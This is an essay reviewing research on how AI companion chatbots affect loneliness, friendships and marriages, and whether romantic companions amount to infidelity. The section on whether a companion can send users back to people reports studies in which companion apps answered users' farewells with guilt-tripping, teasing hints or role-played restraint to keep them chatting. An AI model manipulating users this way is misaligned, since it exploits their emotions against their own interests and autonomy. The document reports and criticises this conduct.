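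Their next study, *The Effects of Instant Messaging on the Quality of Adolescents' Existing Friendships* (2009), handled the second problem better by surveying 812 teenagers twice, six months apart. Those who messaged more at the start had slightly better friendships six months later, after adjustment for initial friendship quality. The coefficient was 0.06, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Friendship quality at the start did not predict later messaging, which makes it less likely that the result arose because good friendships led teenagers to message more.

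Valkenburg and Peter attribute the benefit to self-disclosure. Teenagers typed things to their friends that they found hard to say in person, such as whom they were in love with or what they were ashamed of, and this brought them closer. By the paper's own figures, disclosure accounts for about 30% of the effect, although Valkenburg and Peter present it as the whole explanation. The estimate for the remainder is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

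That mechanism does not apply to companions. A teenager who tells Replika a secret may feel as relieved as one who texts it to a friend, but has not confided in the friend. The closer parallel is the public chatroom, where Valkenburg and Peter found no benefit, even though a stranger met there can become a friend. They warn in the later study that their positive results may hold only for messaging. The research on teenagers gives good reason to doubt that screen time must harm friendships, but the claim that companions improve human relationships needs a different mechanism, such as practice, confidence or better moods.

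### What Replika users said before 2025

The best-known evidence for the complement view comes from a survey of students in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika users and surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the app for more than a month. On a standard loneliness scale, 90% of the students counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium or high support from other people.

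The survey asked the students to describe in their own words how Replika had affected their human relationships, and researchers categorized the answers. The main comparison left out 30 students who had written, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% described Replika stimulating their human relationships, 8% described it displacing them, and 69% reported neither. Among the 30, 37% (about 11 people) described stimulation, 13% (about 4) described displacement, and 50% reported neither.

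So roughly three times as many students reported a social gain as a social loss. One said that Replika's advice had made it easier to handle stress in a current relationship, and another had learned from it to be "more empathetic and human". The 69% are harder to interpret because the question was optional. A student who wrote nothing about human relationships may have seen no effect, or may not have wanted to type an answer at the end of a survey that took up to an hour. Either way, most students did not report that Replika had changed their relationships with other people.

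In January and February 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users, recruited through Reddit, and 135 people from the United States and Britain who did not use a companion. Users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected three parts of their lives, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. Non-users read a description of the app and rated how they thought such a relationship would affect them.

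| Average rating of the effect on | Replika users | Non-users, imagining it |
|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |

Almost no Replika users reported harm, but the most common answer for social interactions, and for family and friends, was neutral. Users reported the smallest benefit for family and friends. Those who saw Replika as most human-like reported the largest benefits. A more human-like companion may help more, or people with greater social needs may both see a chatbot as more human and benefit more from it, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

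The comparison shows that people who had chosen a companion and kept it liked its effects more than non-users expected to. The same would probably be true of many other things people choose and keep. The comparison does not show that users had better relationships than non-users, because nobody measured the relationships. Guingrich and Graziano have since tested the effects of a companion in a randomised experiment, which is a much better way to measure them.

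Both surveys are dated. They cover a version of Replika based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and their participants had sought out what was then an unusual app. Today's companions are much better at conversation, which could make them better coaches but also harder to stop using.

### A companion beside a spouse or friends

Some people who already have partners use AI companions, for different reasons. One woman interviewed for New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* used her AI boyfriend to cope with a real boyfriend who was verbally abusive. Another turned to hers for the sex she could no longer have with her husband, who was dying of multiple sclerosis.

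Both companions supplement a human relationship in that the relationship continues, but its continuing is not equally good in both cases. The dying man's wife can stay with him and still have something he can't give her, although only he could say whether the arrangement would hurt him. The other woman may be staying longer with a man she would do better to leave. A survey that counted every couple still together as a success for the companion would misclassify her case.

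Users can also become so attached to a companion that calling it a supplement seems odd. Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick questioned 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72 who described their relationship with the chatbot as romantic, according to Futurism's *Crotch Spawn*. Many said they were in love, and some had role-played marriage, buying a home or pregnancy. A 36-year-old man quoted in The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* called his Replika "one of the most important beings for me". PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* suggests that the survey's anonymity may have made people more candid about relationships that others look down on.

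People can love a child, a spouse and a dog at once, so strong feelings for a chatbot don't by themselves show that the user's other relationships have suffered. But someone this attached is doing more than passing the time when friends are unavailable.

### The users who left

A serious problem with the surveys of Replika users is that they reached people who had kept using the app. Maples and colleagues required more than a month of use, so they missed anyone who had deleted Replika after two bad weeks. Guingrich and Graziano recruited from a forum for Replika users, where people who regret using the app have little reason to stay.

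This could produce a ratio like the one Maples and colleagues found even if Replika helped and harmed equal numbers of people. Suppose 1,000 students download the app, and it improves relationships for 300, damages them for another 300, and makes no difference to the rest. If 60% of the students it helped but only 20% of those it harmed are still using it after a month, a survey at that point could reach 180 students it helped and 60 it harmed, a ratio of three to one.

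The bias could also run the other way. A student who gains confidence and makes friends may no longer need Replika and delete it, while one who has lost touch with everybody may keep it for years. Guingrich and Graziano raise the first possibility and call for research on former users. In the first month or two, people probably leave mainly because they dislike the app or get bored, since building a social life takes longer than that. The published ratio is therefore more likely to overstate Replika's benefits than to understate them, but nobody can say by how much.

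Someone who is fond of a companion, and perhaps pays for it, also has a motive to believe that it is good for them, and will tend to credit it when a friendship goes well. Neither survey asked the users' friends, who are best placed to correct that impression.

### Relief, fifteen minutes at a time

Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers choose who chats with a companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid people recruited online to spend 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity and to rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Some participants chatted with Jessie, a companion the researchers built from a GPT-3 model. Others chatted with another participant or with a version of Jessie presented as human, watched YouTube, or sat without any device.

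| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with the companion reduced loneliness by about as much as chatting with a person did. The groups were small, with 54 people in the first row and 46 in the second, but a later experiment with 1,381 participants also found that the companion reduced loneliness. Warmth mattered in that experiment, where Jessie, by then running on the newer GPT-4, lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. Much of the difference seemed to come from whether participants felt heard.

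The experiment is good evidence that companions comfort people, and the result is hard to attribute to the enthusiasm of fans. But it compared the chatbot with a stranger whom the researchers were also paying to type for 15 minutes, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a phone call to a friend or relative.

In a longer experiment, 314 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during the daily chats, but the benefit didn't build up, as one would expect if each chat gives only temporary relief. Between the second day and the fifth, loneliness after the chat fell 4 points, from 32.9 to 28.9. It also fell 4 points in the group that never chatted, from 37.1 to 33.1. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions themselves may have felt like a sign of care.

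Temporary relief is still valuable, and it may matter a great deal to someone alone at night. But it does not amount to a better social life, and none of these experiments measured whether participants saw or called anyone. The result is equally compatible with the displacement view, which holds that such relief is part of the problem. De Freitas and colleagues leave open what happens over periods much longer than a week.

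### What users said in 2026

Elon University's May 2026 survey defines companion users loosely, so it covers a much broader group than the Replika studies did. Of its 1,000 American respondents, two-thirds had used a chatbot for entertainment in the previous six months and only a fifth had used one when they felt lonely, so most are not the kind of companion users people worry about. But because the survey includes light and indifferent users, its results depend less on the enthusiasm of people who have stayed with an app for years.

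When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% of respondents chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% said they valued both similarly. Elon University found that 53% turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with others, and half said it was at least moderately helpful in handling social situations. For problems in romantic or sexual relationships, the share was 39%. Some people with partners also say an AI companion has improved their relationship, but only research on couples can check this.

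Of the respondents whom the survey classed as low in sociability, 28% found AI very helpful with social situations, compared with 15% of the most sociable. They were also about twice as likely to say that AI was sometimes more reliable or supportive than their friends or family (27% against 13%). The complement view predicts the first result, because shy people have the most to gain from a patient adviser. The second could mean that companions make up for unreliable friends, or that people with a companion start to judge their friends more harshly, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

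Preferring people also doesn't mean spending time with them, since someone with no friends could still prefer to talk to one. Some of the confiding that Elon recorded looks like displacement, even if the users are grateful for it. One respondent told a chatbot "how depressed I really am" while putting on a fake smile so that friends and family wouldn't worry. The chatbot may be helping that person cope, but it may also be making it easier to hide a serious illness from the people who could help.

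Two polls by the survey firm Verasight, dated 11 May 2026, suggest that chatbots can ease loneliness while weakening people's sense of social connection. In *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10% of US adults said that chatbots had eased their loneliness and 5% that they had worsened it. In *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), 10% reported an improvement and 16% a decline. Each poll had about 500 respondents, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

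That pattern would fit Marta, who feels less lonely and talks to her sister less. But the two polls' results differ even on a much simpler question. In the first, 40% of respondents said they had never interacted with a chatbot, compared with 26% in the second. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large between two samples of the same population on the same day, so respondents must have understood the questions differently or the samples must have differed in some other way. The contrast between loneliness and connection is plausible, but these polls are weak evidence for it.

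### Can a companion send its users back to people?

Some of these doubts are about the companions now on sale and would not necessarily apply to ones designed differently. A designer could have the chatbot ask after the user's friends, suggest phoning one of them, help with a difficult message, and end the conversation at bedtime. A user who trusted the chatbot would then have a reason to contact somebody else. For example, when Marta complained about Tom, it could ask whether she had told him.

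It is technically possible to build a companion that encourages users to contact other people. A company could test one fairly easily by giving it to randomly chosen users and asking a few months later how often they see their friends. The main obstacles come from users and business incentives. Someone with nobody to phone will get little from the suggestion, and someone who finds it annoying can switch to a companion that never makes it. A company that earns money from subscriptions or attention would also lose revenue if the suggestions worked so well that users no longer needed the product.

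*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and two of the same colleagues, found signs of that conflict in how companions respond when a user tries to leave. The study examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. Across five of the apps, the chatbots answered more than a third of farewells with an emotional appeal. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss, and some role-played holding the user back by the arm. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no such replies, so these appeals are avoidable.

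In experiments with American adults, people who received the appeals sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who received a neutral reply. The multiple is so large partly because most people stop typing once they have said goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the more coercive replies also made them want to abandon the app. A few extra minutes of chat don't end a friendship, but an app that pressures users to stay is unlikely to encourage them to spend time with other people.

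In the Elon survey, 27% of users said that AI sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking, but only 6% said it seemed to discourage them from talking to other people. The first figure is more believable because users can easily see when a chatbot prolongs a conversation. The second would miss an app that kept users from their friends just by being pleasant and always available, because they would not see that as discouragement.

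Lawmakers have started to regulate these designs. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users the operator knows are minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours during continuing use. The law doesn't require these recurring reminders for adults or address whether a companion replaces social contact. The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 went further. They barred providers from designing products with the goal of replacing social interaction, prohibited them from obstructing users who want to leave, and called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well. The ban on a design goal is hard to enforce because a company can deny having that goal, but a regulator can easily check how an app responds when users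 try to leave. The reminders will reach few people, since the average Character.AI user in the study by Zhang and colleagues chatted for far less than two hours a day.

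## The selection view: loneliness and troubled relationships come first

The selection view is that companions may hardly change their users' relationships, whereas the displacement and complement views both assume that they do change them. On the selection view, heavy users have fewer friends or unhappier marriages than other people because lonely and unhappy people are the ones who look for a companion. Marta knew nobody but Tom in her new city when she started talking to ChatGPT. A survey that week would have recorded a lonely chatbot user, although the chatbot had hardly had time to affect her.

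Selection almost certainly explains some of the link between using AI companions and having poor relationships, because loneliness very likely influences who wants company from a chatbot. The dispute is about how much of the link selection doesn't explain.

### How selection can look like displacement

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, AI companions have no effect on anyone's social life. People with few friends have more reason to try one, so 30% of them do, compared with 5% of everyone else.

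| | People | Hours a week with others | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few friends | 200 | 4 | 60 | 140 |
| Plenty of friends | 800 | 12 | 40 | 760 |

The 100 users spend an average of 7.2 hours a week with other people ((60 × 4 + 40 × 12) ÷ 100), and the 900 non-users spend 10.8. A survey of the town would find a gap of 3.6 hours, as the displacement view predicts, although nobody has given up any time with friends. If people with few friends also chat for longer each day, the heaviest users will see other people least, which will look even more like an effect of the chatbot.

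Researchers usually address this by comparing users with non-users who have equally many friends. Here, that removes the gap completely if they know which group each person belongs to, because the gap within each group is zero. But questionnaires measure friendship crudely. If the survey puts one person in ten in the wrong group, the average gap after adjustment is still about 1.8 hours, half the original. A reader could easily mistake it for a real effect because it remains after the adjustment.

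Selection of this kind could produce the 0.35 correlation that Xiao found between companion use and loneliness among young Chinese users. It could also produce the link between Character.AI use and less time with people, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in their second survey.

But having a small social circle may affect people's use of companions less than it does in the imaginary town. In their earlier Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 11.8% of users named companionship as their main purpose, and that users whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were about 3 percentage points more likely to do so. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. However, everyone in that sample already used Character.AI, and the strongest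 selection may happen earlier, when people decide whether to sign up.

Personality may matter too. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found that how much people used companion chatbots did not directly predict their loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), social network size and problematic use helped explain it. Neuroticism usually comes before chatbot use, as the selection view requires, but problematic use cannot, so the result is also consistent with chatbots affecting loneliness.

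### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can remove the effect of fixed differences between people by comparing each person with their own average. Suppose Ana and Ben rate their loneliness several times over a year on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana averages 5 and Ben averages 2. Researchers ignore this difference and look only at how far each rating is from that person's average. In spring, Ben gives a 4, which is high for him. If he then uses chatbots more than usual in summer, and other people tend to follow the same pattern, loneliness predicts later use.

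With both quantities expressed as departures from a person's own average, a simple version of the model is:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

Here *a* and *c* measure how long a lonely spell or a chatbot habit lasts. The coefficient *d* is positive if people use chatbots more after being lonelier than usual, as the selection view predicts, and *b* is positive if chatbots make people lonelier. A shy temperament or a long-standing disability can't produce either result just by making someone lonely all year, because subtracting each person's average removes constant differences.

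The method needs a lot of data. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, researchers surveyed students three times, but the model they built with this method did not produce a stable solution. In the simpler model they used instead, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness between the second and third surveys, but also more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

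### Folk and Dunn's year-long study

The best evidence on whether loneliness or AI companionship comes first is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), published in *Psychological Science* in April. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Their average age was 40, and half lived in Britain.

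Each survey asked how often participants had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated and with a broader measure of social connection.

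| What came first | What followed four months later | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional isolation | More social chatbot use | Yes |
| Less social connection | More social chatbot use | Yes |
| More social chatbot use | More emotional isolation | Yes |
| More social chatbot use | Less social connection | No significant link |

Folk told 404 Media that the links between chatbot use and emotional isolation were small and about equally strong in both directions.

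The selection view has stronger support here, because loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures. The displacement view is supported by the rise in isolation after chatbot use, but that rise appeared only on the single question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. That is plausible, but the result on the single question could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. The lack of a link to social connection also doesn't prove that chatbots leave it unharmed, since a small effect is easy to miss.

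These results give little support to the complement view. If companions gave users lasting confidence with people, greater chatbot use should have led to less loneliness or more connection, but Folk and Dunn found neither. A minority of users could still benefit in this way, as could people who use a companion differently from someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT whether to change jobs.

Both outcomes are feelings, so the study does not directly test displacement. Folk himself thinks the results would fit people talking to AI instead of having more rewarding conversations with a person, but testing that requires measuring time spent with people.

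Comparing people with themselves doesn't rule out other changes during the year, such as losing a job. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, becoming a parent or going through a break-up. Break-ups predicted lower social connection, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the idea that people typically turn to chatbots after a relationship ends, but few people have a break-up in any four-month period, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A list of events also misses marriages that slowly get worse, and an unhappy spouse may turn to a romantic AI companion long before any break-up.

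There is less evidence from other groups. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. We would expect this pattern from selection alone, though according to the review, long-term evidence on adolescents is especially limited.

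Loneliness does not always lead people to use technology more, however. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over through four surveys between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), but loneliness did not predict later social use of the internet. Loneliness does predict chatbot use, perhaps because a chatbot is available even to people with nobody to write to, whereas social use of the internet requires someone who will reply.

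### Older adults with few ties

In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) found that people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. If companions simply attracted lonely people and did nothing for them, the users should have been lonelier. The researchers surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in spring 2026, of whom 168 had used AI in the previous three months for company, to share their feelings or for reassurance. Most of these users used Doubao, a general chatbot.

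Users had fewer human ties than non-users, averaging 14.4 against 16.6 on a 30-point scale. The scale covers contact with family and friends, people to confide in and people who would help. Yet users were less lonely than non-users. The difference in loneliness was largest among people with the fewest ties, after adjustment for age, education, income, health, bereavement and confidence with smartphones.

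| Score for human ties | Loneliness of non-users (3 to 9) | Loneliness of users (3 to 9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Non-users with more social ties were much less lonely, while users' loneliness hardly varied with the number of ties they had, as one would expect if the chatbot made up for some of the missing company. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a similar pattern in a large study of Japanese adults, where the association between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people.

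But selection can also make companions look better than they are. A 75-year-old with few friends who has learned to chat with Doubao may be more curious and energetic than an equally isolated neighbour who hasn't, and might have been less lonely than that neighbour even without it. The users in Guangzhou were more educated and more confident with smartphones than the non-users. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both, but they couldn't adjust for how lonely people had been before they started or why they started. They also point out that people with many ties are less lonely to begin with, which could shrink the difference between users and non-users in that group regardless of what the chatbot does.

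The results seem to conflict with the Character.AI survey, in which network size made no clear difference to the link between companionship use and well-being, but the two studies compared different groups. Chen and colleagues compared people who sought company from AI with people who didn't, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues compared companionship users with other users of the same app, most of them decades younger.

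Users who were more dependent on AI, however, were lonelier. Chen and colleagues asked the 168 users whether they relied on AI to calm down, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, and found it hard to stop using it or to manage their emotions without it. Each additional point on this five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar ties. One survey can't show whether lonely people become dependent or dependence makes them lonelier.

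### People with few alternatives

People who were already isolated when they started using an AI companion have little human contact for it to displace. Without a chatbot, someone who can't leave the house might spend the evening watching television or in silence, and advice to see friends instead is useless to them.

AI companions could still harm isolated people. If a widower gets two visits a week, losing one halves his contact with people. That could happen even if he never prefers the chatbot to his visitors, for instance if his daughter comes less often because he seems to be coping.

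The length of the isolation also matters. A recently bereaved woman may need company at night for some months and then be ready to see more people. An AI companion could help her through those months, or it could become a habit that outlasts them and slows her return to social life. Someone who is permanently housebound may have no such return to delay, so the same habit does less harm.

In the Guangzhou survey, 42% of the 76 people bereaved in the previous year used AI for company, hardly more than the 39% of everyone else. People who had difficulty with daily activities were no more likely than others to use it. People with few social ties were much more likely to, at 56% compared with 34% of the rest. Among users, the recently bereaved were about 1.3 points lonelier than the others after adjustment, so a companion doesn't remove the loneliness of losing someone. The researchers recruited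 participants in person at health centres and community events, so they will have missed many people who rarely go out.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. This is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people tend to join such programmes when they are loneliest, and some would have felt better anyway. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, says that a chatbot can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

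Research on students is a poor guide to how chatbots affect people who are already lonely. Dunn, senior author of an experiment with first-year students, notes in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that students have many opportunities to socialise. A chatbot that does little for students could do more for someone without such opportunities. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and have nothing else. But the Association for Psychological Science reports that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be more vulnerable to further isolation.

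### When both views are true

Selection and displacement can both occur. A man may start using a companion because he is lonely and has few friends, then see those friends less as a result. If that makes him lonelier, he has another reason to chat. Folk told 404 Media that his results suggest this kind of negative feedback loop. He cautioned against calling it a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could be increasing both loneliness and chatbot use.

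Another reason for caution about that word is that the effect of a loop made of two weak links soon fades. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness increases chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that chatbot use affects later loneliness equally strongly. One trip round the loop then adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations of loneliness. These numbers are invented, but Folk's description of the effects as small suggests that the average user is not in a runaway spiral.

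An average can hide people for whom both links are strong. If each link were 0.7, one trip round the loop would add about half (0.49) of the original rise, and such a person could be in serious trouble. Finding these people would require many more observations per person than four surveys provide.

Better data could separate the two processes, because they lead to different predictions.

| What researchers could observe | Selection alone | Displacement alone | Both |
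|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with people before the first chat | Already low | Ordinary | Already low |
| Contact after starting, compared with similar non-users | No extra fall | Falls | Falls |
| Contact after the app becomes unavailable | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Companion use after lonely people gain human company | Falls | No change | Falls |

To fill in the top two rows, researchers would have to recruit people before they start using companions and track their contact with others every week or so, ideally through diaries. Researchers could also study existing users after a companion service shuts down unexpectedly, although contact might recover slowly if users' friends had drifted away. For the last row, a charity with too few volunteers to visit everyone could choose by lottery whom to visit first, and researchers could compare companion use between the people visited and those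 still waiting.

A panel study like Folk and Dunn's could do this if it also asked how many hours participants spend with friends and family. In each of their surveys, at least 70% of participants reported no social use of chatbots, so a similar panel will probably include some people who start using them socially during the year.

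## The rival view: a romantic companion can be a form of infidelity

Much of what troubles people whose partner has a romantic AI companion has little to do with the hours spent on it. A man who chats with an AI girlfriend only on the train to work takes no time from his wife, yet she may be as upset to find the messages as if he had written them to a colleague. On the rival view, she has good reason to be upset, because he has given away something the couple had reserved for each other, and how long he spent doing so matters little.

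### The case for calling it infidelity

Infidelity usually means breaking a couple's sexual or emotional exclusivity in a way that diverts love or attention from the partner, according to News Arena India's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026). That definition doesn't require the love to go to someone who can return it. The man on the train flirts, confides, looks forward to the next conversation and hides his phone, much as he would in an affair with a colleague.

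Hiding a companion can itself hurt a partner. A wife who discovers her husband's companion after eight months also learns that he has misled her all that time, and she may wonder what else he has kept from her. Many users with partners seem to hide their use. Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *Is It Cheating If Your Affair Is with AI?*, a therapist's blog post, treats secrecy as the main problem and says that flirting with a chatbot is not automatically cheating if the partner knows about it.

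The intimacy can also be real on the user's side. *Flirting With or Through Media* describes an experiment in which participants became sexually aroused while chatting with a sexualised chatbot, although most of them knew it was a bot. Pornography can also arouse people, but they don't usually confide in it, whereas a romantic companion can be used for both sex and confiding. Some partners would mind the confiding more than the sex. YouGov's *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?* reports that 40% of Britons surveyed thought a purely sexual affair would be worse, while 25% thought a purely emotional one would be.

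Comparison with the companion may be harder to get over than either. A therapist writing for HealthyWomen quotes a client who had read her partner's chats. Many were about his day at work, and she found in the replies "more poignant, thoughtful reassurance than I can usually offer". She could not console herself, as she could have with a human rival, that the companion had bad days too. She might have felt just as inadequate if her partner had shown her the chats himself.

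Dashnaw's post offers a simple test, which is to replace "AI" with "neighbor" or "co-worker" in the story. If the new version would describe infidelity, the original counts as infidelity too under this test.

### The case for treating it as fiction or a sex toy

That test assumes the point in dispute. Much of the damage from an affair with a neighbour happens because the neighbour is a person. She could become pregnant, pass on an infection, gossip about the marriage or ask the husband to move in with her. The test would also condemn things that many couples tolerate. A wife who uses a vibrator or rereads a favourite love scene would count as unfaithful, because she would be unfaithful if a neighbour took the place of the vibrator or the hero.

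People who take the opposing view therefore see a companion as an elaborate form of private fantasy. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of romances between people and AI, describes an online debate in which some users pointed out that they can rewrite an AI's responses and that it "cannot provide a future". InsideHook's *Yes, AI Relationships Count As Cheating* even mentions people who say that their AI companions may have saved their human relationships.

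The comparison with fiction is weaker for someone who talks to the same character every night about real problems. Another user in that debate argued that dating an AI takes more emotional investment than playing a game. Classifying something as a sex toy also does little to settle whether using it is infidelity. In *Investigating the differences between females perceive same-gender and heterogender sex robots*, 78% of the women surveyed agreed that sex robots are a kind of sex product, yet 68% agreed that a partner who bought or used one would be doing something similar to cheating.

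The opposing case is most convincing about consequences, because there is no other person for the spouse to leave the marriage for. It is much weaker against the complaint about secrecy, since a husband can betray his wife's trust by hiding debts, even if nobody else is involved. It hardly addresses the complaint about comparison, because a fictional rival can still make a real partner feel second-best.

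### What people count as cheating

Opinion polls give some idea of how a partner is likely to react to finding out, though they can't show which side is right. The shares in the table below range from 30% to 82%.

The lowest figure comes from Britain, where YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,882 people in July. Two surveys of single Americans found somewhat higher figures. The Kinsey Institute, a centre for research on sex and relationships, conducted one with the website DatingAdvice.com, which Mendelson (2025) describes in *What Infidelity Looks Like In Modern Relationships*. The dating company Match (2025) funded the other, and a radio station's summary, Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?* (2025), gives one of its results.

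Higher figures come from a Canadian survey and a poll by the industry website AI Girlfriend Coach (2026). The Canadian survey was still unpublished when News Arena India described it in July 2026. The highest figure comes from an Italian survey. *Having sex with artificial intelligence, the final frontier of sin* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the adult platform Xlovecam commissioned it.

| Respondents | What they judged | Share who called it cheating |
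|---|---|---|
| 1,882 British adults | Romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot | 30% |
| 2,000 single US adults | Sexting with an AI companion or chatbot | About a third |
| 10,555 people in the online debate | Dating an AI | 38% |
| 5,001 single US adults | Having an AI boyfriend or girlfriend | 40% |
| 1,815 Canadian adults | A partner's use of a romantic companion | About half |
| 1,709 US adults | A partner's romantic or sexual relationship with an AI | 50.5% |
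| 1,000 Italian adults | A partner's sex with an AI | 82% |

Much of the gap between Britain and Canada may come from the answer options. YouGov let people say that something was "not harmless" without being cheating, and 41% chose this for such conversations with chatbots. Only 10% called them harmless. Counting those who called them cheating, 71% of Britons disapproved to some degree, close to the roughly three-quarters of Canadians who said they would react negatively. If YouGov had offered only yes and no, and half of those who chose the middle answer had said yes, the British figure would have been about 50%.

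Of the six economies in another YouGov survey, Britain had the smallest share of people who thought that AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellbeing. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that the share was 9% in Britain, compared with 20% in the United States and 50% in Indonesia.

People also draw the line at different points. In AI Girlfriend Coach's poll, 33.4% said that any romantic or sexual interaction with an AI was cheating, and another 17.1% said it became cheating once the partner grew attached. The Kinsey Institute's results don't quite fit this pattern. According to VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners—With AI*, 29% of the singles called a romantic connection with an AI infidelity, slightly fewer than said the same about sexting, whereas the poll suggests that more people should object to a relationship than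 to one evening's sexting. The article's headline figure of 61% seems to be the sum of those two shares, which would be right only if nobody had objected to both.

People's judgements also depend on whose behaviour they are judging. About half of the Italians said that sex with an AI was not infidelity, but 82% objected when the user was their own partner. Some of this difference is surely a double standard, but some may come from wording. O'Sullivan describes the 82% both as people who would call it betrayal and as people who "would not accept it" in their relationship, and someone can refuse to accept a partner's behaviour without considering it cheating.

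Women were stricter than men in Britain (38% against 22%). The same was true in Canada, where women were about twice as likely as men to call a partner's use of a romantic companion cheating. Religious and socially conservative Canadians were also stricter. These differences make the online poll hard to interpret, because anyone who saw it could vote and the makeup of the voters is unknown.

Where people place chatbots among other behaviours is more informative than any single percentage, because the same respondents answered in the same way each time. YouGov asked about twelve behaviours, including these:

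| Behaviour | Cheating | Not harmless, but not cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Using a dating app | 80% | 12% |
| Forming a deep emotional attachment to someone else | 52% | 32% |
| Engaging directly with sexual content creators | 47% | 33% |
| Romantic or sexual conversations with an AI chatbot | 30% | 41% |
| Flirting | 26% | 50% |
| Fantasising about sex or intimacy with someone else | 16% | 44% |

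Britons ranked chatbots close to flirting as a form of infidelity, above private fantasy and well below contact with a real person who might respond. The American singles ranked these behaviours similarly. A fifth of them called watching pornography infidelity, a third said the same about sexting with an AI, and 45% about sending money or gifts to a webcam model. Sexting with another human drew objections from 72%, more than twice the share for an AI, so VICE's description of bots as "just a step behind actual people" understates the gap.

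The Canadian respondents were harsher. They reacted about as badly to a partner's use of romantic companions as to dating apps and webcamming, both of which involve another person, and more negatively than to AI pornography or sex toys. But they were rating how they would feel, and someone could be equally upset by a spouse's dating profile and AI companion yet consider only the dating profile cheating.

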